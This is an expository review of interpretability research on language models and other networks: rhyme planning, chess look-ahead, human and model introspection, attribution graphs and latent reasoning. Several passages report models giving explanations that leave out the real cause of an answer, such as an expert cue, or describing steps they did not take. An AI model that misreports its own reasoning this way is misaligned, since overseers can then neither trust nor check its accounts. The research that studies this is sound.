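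Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign that they had planned a rhyme at the newline. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, activating a feature for a rhyming word at the newline made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 lines, but it didn't change the rhyme at the end of that line.

That failure could have been due to choosing the wrong features, so Jacopin also ran a test that didn't depend on features. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He then replaced Gemma's entire internal state at the newline in one poem with its state from the other. The next line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The two states were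 measurably different, so the newline contained information about the preceding word. In this model, though, that information seems to be a trace that plays little or no part in choosing the rhyme. The model could still use the original rhyming word in the third line.

Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation of it. His models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and planning may appear only in larger ones. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes at the newline become able to predict the rhyme as Qwen, Gemma and Llama models get larger. This fits the suggestion, but probes can't distinguish a plan from a trace. Interventions can be ambiguous too, and *What's the plan?* (2026) warns that if all the words in a rhyme group ended in the same token, an intervention might replace that token and not the rhyme, although rhyming words don't always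 share one. The evidence for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku remains good, but nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the full experiment, because the model and the features are proprietary.

### Looking ahead in chess

Games make it easier to check for planning, because researchers can work out the best future moves independently. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so that it chose each move in one forward pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve but a weaker network could not. In each puzzle, the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move.

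The network represents each square of the board separately, so the researchers could test one square at a time. They replaced the activity on a square with activity from a slightly altered board and measured how much less likely the correct first move became. In one of the middle layers, doing this to the *third* move's destination was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's destination and the square changed in the altered board, even the most important square in each puzzle had much less effect on average.

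They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. A single number controls how much information flows between those two squares, and setting it to zero often had a bigger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 such numbers to zero together. A probe also identified the third move's destination 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't simply computing the move itself.

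Together, the probe and the interventions are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, at least in difficult positions. The probe alone wouldn't have shown whether Leela used the information it found, and without the probe, the square might have been important for some other reason. The puzzles aren't typical, though, because in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other puzzles.

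Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network looks ahead to the fifth and even the seventh move, and that it considers more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often chose the alternative. Probes can also detect the opponent's moves, but intervening on the squares where those moves land has little direct effect. The network may use this information indirectly, or the information may be a by-product that the network doesn't use.

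Another example is an agent that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Nobody had programmed the agent to plan, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find plans in its internal activity, tracked how they formed, and changed them to confirm that they influenced its actions. The agent's planning method resembles a search that works forwards and backwards at the same time. The plans emerged in training together with an ability to benefit from extra computing time, which is what we would expect if the agent uses that time to plan.

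Even a real intermediate step doesn't always determine the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first after an intermediate layer but the network finally chose a different one. The tests from the 2024 study showed that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. In 87% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quieter one.

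The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play, so they altered the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved, so the caution is sometimes useful. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have expected the network to find the right move without the change.

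## Can a system describe its own automatic processes?

Unlike chess networks, people and language models can answer questions about how they reached a decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people who explain a decision often know no more about how they reached it than a stranger would.

In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. The researchers found this effect by accident and aren't sure what caused it. Shoppers may habitually look at everything before they choose, which would favour the last pair they see.

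Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging which causes are plausible, not by observing what caused it. These judgments often rely on ideas they share with everyone around them. For example, the knit of a stocking seems a more plausible reason for preferring it than its place on a table. Such explanations are sometimes right, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

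In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were expected to answer "Tide" more often when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the target word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these reports didn't match the real influence. For some target words, nobody reported an influence. For another, the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably affected.

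Nisbett and Bellows then tested whether people's explanations draw on any knowledge that outsiders lack. Participants read a woman's long application for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who never saw the application guessed how such facts would affect a rating.

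| Quality | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter test of awareness, in which a person's report must be both correct and more accurate than the guess of someone who has only a general description of the situation.

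### When can we trust what people report?

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller reanalysed the job application study and found clear evidence that participants had access to their own mental processes. They object that the original researchers used inappropriate statistical tests, never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute. They also argue that the researchers defined a cause in a way that ruled out access to it.

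That last objection matters for the stocking study because the effect of position appears only when someone counts many people's choices, and each shopper knew only their own. Suppose that 40 of 100 shoppers chose the rightmost pair, when chance alone would predict 25. As many as 25 of those 40 might have chosen the same pair wherever it was placed, so they could be right to deny that position affected their choice.

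Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. Later experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues are harder to explain this way. The researchers asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they hadn't picked.

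Another objection is that the stocking study tested whether shoppers knew what caused their choice, not whether they could describe how they chose. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that these are different. On this view, a shopper might accurately report comparing the weave of each pair without knowing why the last one looked best.

Herbert Simon, who used the example of the ant on the beach, also helped develop a theory of when people's reports are reliable. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can report information they paid attention to, as long as someone asks them soon afterwards what they remember of a particular occasion. If they never paid attention to the information, they have to infer it, and this is when their reports go wrong. In one study they cite, participants sorting cards said which rule they were following on each trial, and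 they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Practice can reduce what people can report. In another study that Ericsson and Simon discuss, participants learned to pair A with B and B with C, which made it easier to pair A with C. Most reported using at least one of the linking words. A group that practised the final list ten more times reported fewer linking words, which suggests that they had started going directly from A to C. If so, their reports may have left out the intermediate step because it no longer happened.

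Ericsson and Simon also complain that most of the studies in the 1977 review waited too long before asking people about their thinking. Nisbett and Wilson say that they and others usually asked within seconds or minutes. The stocking interviewer asked as soon as a shopper announced a choice, so delay can't explain that result. More likely, the shoppers had never thought about position as a reason, so they had nothing to remember.

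The two sides largely agree about fast automatic processes. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can often describe intermediate results, and Ericsson and Simon accept that the steps of recognition generally leave nothing in short-term memory to report. For example, someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head by the school method may briefly hold the carried 1 in mind and report it accurately, but someone who recognises a friend usually has no such intermediate result to report.

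### The model that carried the one

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, a step that did not appear in its attribution graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, where people describe carrying. It learned to add in one forward pass because training adjusted its connections until the answers were right, and nothing forced the resulting mechanism to match the explanations it had learned to give.

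The model's explanation also fails the stricter test of awareness, and it would fail even if the model did carry the 1, because anyone asked how to add 36 and 59 could give the same explanation. Even a correct explanation would not show that the model had any information about itself.

The model might still have been able to report its method. The forward passes that write an explanation could in principle use attention to access internal activity from the pass that produced "95", but only an experiment can show whether they do.

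### Planting a concept in a model

Lindsey, the addition study's first author, later ran such experiments, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He recorded a model's activity while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a comparison text. He could then plant the concept of capitals in another conversation, without changing the text, by adding the difference to the model's activity there. He told the model that he might plant a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

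In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed a thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the thought before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey planted a concept in a suitable layer at a suitable strength. Some other models also succeeded, but less often.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. That dependence can't run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state. If a researcher stimulates the features for "love" and asks a model what it is thinking about, it may say "love" just because the word has become more likely. To say whether it notices anything unusual, the model must do more than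 repeat a likely word, but a correct answer is still only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

In another experiment, which resembles the swapped photographs, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong, and the model later called it an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model therefore seems to check its earlier internal state, and a researcher can make it give a false account by altering that state.

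Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail and that planting concepts in a model is very different from ordinary use. The models may also invent some of the details they give, such as describing the planted thought as "overly intense". Even a model that always passed would only be naming a concept active inside it, and might still be unable to say how it adds numbers.

### Simpler explanations for success

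In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model can pass many tests of introspection without examining itself. In one kind of test, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's internal activity while it reads them. They show the model examples from each group and ask it to sort new sentences. The sentences describe acceptable and unacceptable actions, so a model that succeeds may be sorting them by meaning instead of examining its own activity.

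In one version of this test, probes that used only the input, before any layer had processed it, sorted the sentences at least as well as the model. In another, Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels that defined the groups, so the groups no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always choosing the larger group.

They found the same problem in a test of whether models can detect how strongly they hold a belief. For example, a model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris might be given a text that says it is Rome. It then has to predict a label that depends on how strongly its internal activity favours one of the answers. On one version, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a probe given only the equivalent of "France" and "Rome" was right 57%.

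Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a planted concept is different because it doesn't appear in the text. But the original experiment can't show whether a model detects planted thoughts or only that its internal state is unusual. So they added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activity. Four open models often reported these prompted concepts as planted thoughts, even when the instructions told them to distinguish prompted concepts from planted ones.

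Singh and colleagues point out that a very simple rule could detect tampering by reporting it whenever the model's activity exceeded some threshold. That rule alone couldn't name the planted concept, which Claude Opus 4.1 did. But planting a concept also makes related words more likely, and this effect combined with the rule might produce the same answer. Lindsey also accepts that the mechanism could be shallow and specialised. The researchers had no access to the Claude model they wanted to test, so the new trials don't show that it would make the same mistake as the open models.

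### When do accurate reports emerge?

A better test asks about something that a model could not guess from its input or from common sense. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about five attributes of a product. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines. Each character gives every option a score:

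score = p₁ × (attribute 1) + p₂ × (attribute 2) + … + p₅ × (attribute 5)

The weights p₁ to p₅ are the character's preferences, and each attribute runs from 0 to 1. Suppose Samsa's weights are −2 for noise, −1 for price and 0 for everything else. A quiet, expensive machine with a noise of 0.2 and a price of 0.9 scores −1.3. A loud, cheap one with a noise of 0.8 and a price of 0.1 scores −1.7, so he chooses the quiet one. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on choices like this, without showing it the weights.

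They then estimated the weights the model was using from its choices, and asked it in separate conversations to state them as numbers. The model could make the choices well before it could describe how it made them. Early in training, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct ones, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with those behind its choices. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

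The model learned to describe what it had learned to do without any training on descriptions, which qualifies the explanation of the "carried the one" answer. A model can learn to do something without learning to explain it, but sometimes learning to do it is enough to let the model describe it accurately.

Atkinson and colleagues think a model's ability to report its preferences accurately depends on where it stores them. When they removed the newly trained weights layer by layer, the version that reported accurately seemed to store its preferences five or six layers earlier than the version that didn't. They then trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. In both groups, layer 38 mattered most for stating the preferences. The most important layer for making the choices was also 38 in the accurate reporters, but 49 in the others. If a model starts putting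 its preferences into words at layer 38, it may be unable to use information that appears only at layer 49.

An experiment on a 40-layer model supports this idea. The model's reports were much more accurate when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they also trained later ones. But the delay isn't universal. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model learned to report accurately without the delay, and training all the layers of the smaller Qwen3 models taught them the choices but not how to report them. Five fixed preferences are also much easier to state than the steps of a calculation.

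### When an explanation leaves out a cause

Sometimes researchers know what caused a model's answer and can check whether its explanation mentions that cause. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave four models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three of the models, this cue made that answer more common by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. When he asked the models why they had chosen it, three of the four attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

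The process that wrote the explanation may have had no access to the real cause, or it may have used the cue without mentioning it. In the second case, the expert's opinion might, for example, have made the model argue more confidently for the wrong answer. Both possibilities can produce the same transcript, so we can't tell from the omission which is true. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who gave a similar warning about people's reports. He thought that a report could be fairly reliable about what it contained but not about what it omitted.

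Looking inside the model helps only if researchers rule out other explanations for what they find. Eftekharizadeh proposes a control for each of three common kinds of evidence:

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Another possible reason for it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for writing any text | Test other components of similar general importance |
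| Copying activity from the answering process changes the explanation | Any foreign activity would change it | Copy activity from a run with a different cue or neutral text |
| A pattern of activity predicts the cue, and altering it changes the explanation | The pattern is present but unused, and other alterations would do the same | Alter a pattern found by the same method from scrambled cue labels |

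The result that matters is the difference between the real intervention and the control:

specificity = (effect of the real intervention) − (effect of the control)

In one model, a pattern of activity predicted the cue almost perfectly, and altering that pattern had a larger effect than altering a random pattern of similar shape. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the explaining process used the cue, because altering a pattern found from scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which answer the expert had recommended.

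None of the three main models passed the controls. A fourth passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activity by different amounts, which could explain why it passed. Eftekharizadeh says a failed control means only that the claim is "not established", because the explaining process might have used the cue in some way he didn't test. He also requires researchers to choose where to intervene before they see the results, because anyone who tries enough places will find one that seems to work.

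### What is a self-report good for?

A self-report can still be good evidence if it contains details that would be hard to guess. Ericsson and Simon give the example of someone who says they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals. That alone proves little, because it is easy to say. But if the person immediately names particular goals that fit the problem and the rest of their behaviour, they probably remember using them.

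Reports can also predict behaviour, and researchers can check these predictions without knowing the mechanism. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to say how their answers would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were missing. They based the correct responses on the model's behaviour before this training, and also trained it to keep behaving in much the same way. Its behaviour still shifted slightly, and its explanations shifted with it. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request.

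This worked only when the training also kept the model's behaviour fairly stable. Otherwise, the explanations matched its old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the models have complete access to their own computation. If a model correctly predicts that its answer would change without a hint, it has identified that the hint influenced the answer, but not the steps by which it did so.

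Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is still useful for checking the answer, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to get 95. But the account could mislead someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes, because they might look for forgotten carries when the real risk is an estimate that is too far off.

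## Why do present tools leave so much of the computation unexplained?

A model's account of its own mechanism can be wrong, so researchers have to look inside the model, where they often find little they can understand. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The sum and the rhyming couplet come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even in these successful cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

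Researchers with a copy of a network can read and change any number in it. The difficulty is turning billions of these numbers into an account that a person can follow and that still includes whatever produced the answer.

### More concepts than neurons

Single neurons are hard to interpret, probably because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

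Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose a network represents three concepts with these patterns:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Salt | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the number in that concept's row and adds the results. If only Paris is present, the check gives 1 for Paris and −0.5 for the other two, so ignoring negative results leaves the right answer. If Paris and Tuesday are both present, their patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The checks give 0.5 for each of them and −1 for salt, so the answer is still right, but the positive results are weaker. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out and every check gives 0, the same as if none were present.

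The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. But someone who looks only at neuron 1 and sees −0.5 can't tell whether the text is about Tuesday or salt.

### Building a replacement model

To get around superposition, Lindsey and colleagues studied a replacement model, the substitute network whose features they used in their graphs. *Circuit Tracing* explains how to build one. This model keeps the original's attention layers but replaces the neurons in the other layers, called MLP layers, with a much larger set of features. Each feature takes its input from the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP layer there and all later MLP layers.

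Training adjusts the features to make this total as small as possible:

(error in reproducing the MLP layers' outputs) + λ × (penalty for active features)

Without the penalty, the replacement could use huge numbers of features at once, and nobody could interpret them. A larger λ leaves fewer active features but usually a less accurate copy. The researchers built replacements for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small research model with 18 layers. These are the figures for the largest of each:

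| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow, so a reconstruction error of 21.7% doesn't mean that the features explain the other 78.3% of Haiku's behaviour. The 18-layer model's replacement had a smaller error, but when it ran on its own, its top choice for the next token matched the original's only half the time. The test used tokens that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easier tokens would have given a better figure.

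To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. At each layer and token, they add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

These corrections appear in the attribution graph as error nodes. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so anyone who traces a path back from the answer has to stop there.

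*Circuit Tracing* uses two scores to measure how much this matters. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from something other than error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output. The stricter replacement score counts only the influence on the output that leads back to the words of the prompt. For one example graph, made with 10 million features, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a simpler design, in which each feature contributes to only one layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

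Path length probably explains why the two designs differ so much on the stricter score. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of a two-step path but only 41% of a four-step path. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the main design and 3.7 in the simpler one.

However, a shorter path may be less faithful to the original model. On that prompt, the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...", the simpler design showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the main design merged into features in the first layer. Merging them made the graph easier to read but hid a process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark kept strengthening each other. If the original model also uses this process, the tidier graph misrepresents how it works.

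Sometimes error nodes make up almost all of the computation that researchers want to explain. In one test, the researchers asked Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, using scrambled spelling and random capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

Even a graph with no error nodes could describe the wrong mechanism, because two networks can produce the same activity in different ways. The researchers tested for this by making the same change inside the corrected replacement and the original. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew with each further layer. A graph is therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of them.

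### What the graphs leave out by design

The graphs use attention patterns copied from the original model, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. This can leave out the most interesting part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not that attention picked out the earlier word because it followed "Aunt", a mechanism researchers already knew from studying much smaller models.

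The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that respond to correct options and affect the answer, but they had to guess at much of the mechanism.

The graphs also show only active features, although a feature can matter because it is inactive. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. It answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. Only 235 of the 30 million features are active at a typical token, and hardly any of the inactive ones are relevant. The researchers found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts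 about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they first needed a guess about what to look for.

Parallel paths cause a different problem. Haiku can get from "Dallas" to "Austin" by two paths, and if either were enough by itself, removing the other would leave the answer unchanged. A researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. For this reason, *Circuit Tracing* treats some mechanisms as important even if the model could give the same answer without them.

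### A different mechanism for the next prompt

Each attribution graph covers a single prompt, and a similar prompt may involve other features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Each feature responded only in some contexts, and the features became more specialised as the replacement model got larger. Adding features therefore makes the replacement model more accurate but also splits concepts into smaller pieces. Specialised features can also leave gaps in general ones, producing a feature for something like "US cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

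Some connections between features are the same for every prompt, and in principle researchers could study those instead. But millions of features read from and write to the same stream of activity, so even features that are never active together can have strong connections that never affect the model's behaviour. For addition, the researchers were able to ignore most of these connections by considering only features that respond to two-digit sums, but few behaviours have such clear boundaries.

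Newer designs add to the difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, points out that intervening in one layer of a mixture-of-experts model can change which parts of the model run in later layers. Researchers then struggle to separate the effect of their intervention from the effect of running different parts.

### Too large to read

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it to the nodes that most influence the output. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, *Circuit Tracing* gives the cost of different amounts of pruning:

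| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are larger than this, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. To make the diagrams readable, the researchers group nodes by hand and leave out some that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem". They chose not to measure how complete the final diagrams are.

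People also have to name the features, and they make mistakes. When the researchers labelled the addition features from examples of ordinary text, they mislabelled a "6 + 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5". They could correct this by checking each feature on all 10,000 sums. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so mistakes about refusal features are much harder to catch.

### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

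Better data alone might not solve these problems. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave the right answers. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and their connections, and treated three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's behaviours.

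They began by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, but they carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong* because removing it stops only that game.

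Other methods had similar problems. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them directly helped set it. A statistical method for detecting influence between parts of the chip found some real connections, but for *Pitfall* it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, influences the chip's other registers. Another method found patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but this did little to explain how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording conclude that their results "stayed well short" of a satisfying understanding.

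A chip differs from a brain or a language model, and the games were a poor choice for isolating any one function. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Research on two-digit addition comes closer to that. The best interventions in language models also reveal more than removing a transistor, which shows only that a game needs it. For example, replacing a model's Texas features with California features and getting "Sacramento" confirms a specific prediction about what the replaced features represent.

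### Were the neurons readable after all?

Replacement models assume that ordinary neurons are a poor place to look for mechanisms. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated influence on this choice, kept the top ones, and held all the others at their average activity. They then calculated

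faithfulness = (preference with the chosen neurons − preference with none) / (preference of the whole model − preference with none)

where "preference" means how much more strongly the model favours the right verb than the wrong one. If the whole model favours it by 4 points, the chosen neurons by 3.8 and no neurons by 0, faithfulness is 0.95. With about 200 neurons, it was close to 1. Disabling those neurons instead removed nearly all of the preference.

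Earlier studies needed far more units because they measured each MLP layer's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons' activity. Measuring the neurons before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating influence, the neurons did as well as features from sparse autoencoders, another common tool for undoing superposition. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that carry out the step from a city to its state, much like the Texas features in Haiku.

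Because neurons are parts of the original model, this approach avoids the errors of an imperfect copy. But it still treats attention patterns as fixed when tracing influence. Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret, because a neuron that helps to choose a verb in one sentence may do something unrelated in the next. *Circuit Tracing* reports that features were considerably easier to interpret than neurons, according to automated ratings. Superposition may therefore hinder explaining what the important parts do more than it hinders finding them.

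Neurons and learned features are two ways to describe the same activity in a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that there are other ways to divide up that activity, so the evidence doesn't settle which mechanism the features reveal. Careful work on tiny networks has had similar trouble. Barez and colleagues describe three successive studies of networks that learned group operations, such as finding the combined effect of two shuffles. A 2023 study proposed an algorithm, a 2024 study called that account incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 study found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that covered both earlier ones.

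### Reading models that reason in hidden states

Models that reason by feeding their internal state back into themselves, without writing anything down, should be especially hard to interpret. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examined two methods for training such models, Coconut and CODI. They applied each method to two small language models, which passed their state back six times before answering.

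In one problem, Carmen solved three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model had to find her total time. The researchers converted each hidden state into the ten tokens it most resembled. The top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, the results of the expected steps. At best, the researchers found a complete chain of expected steps in 65% to 93% of correctly answered arithmetic problems, depending on the model. Chains were harder to find when the answer was wrong.

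On two sets of logic puzzles, however, the models hardly ever needed their hidden reasoning. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe made them answer immediately, they almost always gave the same answers. The models' good performance seems to come from training on worked solutions rather than from the extra computation.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, asked whether readable steps really come from the feedback of hidden states. They built a control model with similar training to Coconut but with fixed, learned tokens in place of the feedback. Its internal activity matched the expected intermediate results of arithmetic problems more often than CODI's did. They then removed the hidden reasoning from each model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after:

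| Model | Graph puzzles | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |
| Coconut with its training stages partly mixed | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 |
| Control without feedback | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe included the graph puzzles among their sets of logic puzzles, and both teams found that hidden reasoning made little difference to performance on them. It usually helped on arithmetic, although the version of Coconut with mixed training did better without it. Aswal and colleagues also copied hidden states from one arithmetic problem into a run on another. Copying all of them at once pushed the output towards the first problem's answer in most of the models, while copying just one had little effect.

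So the hidden states can affect the answer, but it's unclear whether they do so through the numbers decoded from them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked decoded steps by changing the question and seeing whether the decoded numbers changed to match. But the numbers would also change to match if they were only a by-product of the real calculation. Changing only the hidden 30 in Carmen's problem to 36 and getting 76 instead of 70 would be stronger evidence that the model uses them. The control model shows that researchers can find such numbers without the feedback that was supposed to explain them, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the numbers.

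### Does simplifying always introduce errors?

A mathematical result might seem to show that the search for simple explanations is hopeless. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a "complexity gap theorem" about explanations that are simpler than the model they explain. The theorem measures the complexity of a function f by K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same output as f for every input. It states that

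if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where f is the model, g is the explanation and c is a constant. The proof is short. If g agreed with f on every input, the short program for g would also be a program for f, so f could not be more complex than g.

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on gibberish that nobody will ever type. It also defines an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model's outputs, so it doesn't cover accounts of how the model works inside. The Clock and Pizza networks use different mechanisms but give the same answer to every sum, so they have the same complexity by this measure. If a model gets all 10,000 two-digit sums right, then "it adds the numbers" perfectly explains those answers in Rao's sense, however intricate the mechanism. But that explanation doesn't describe the mechanism, which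 is what Lindsey and colleagues wanted to understand.

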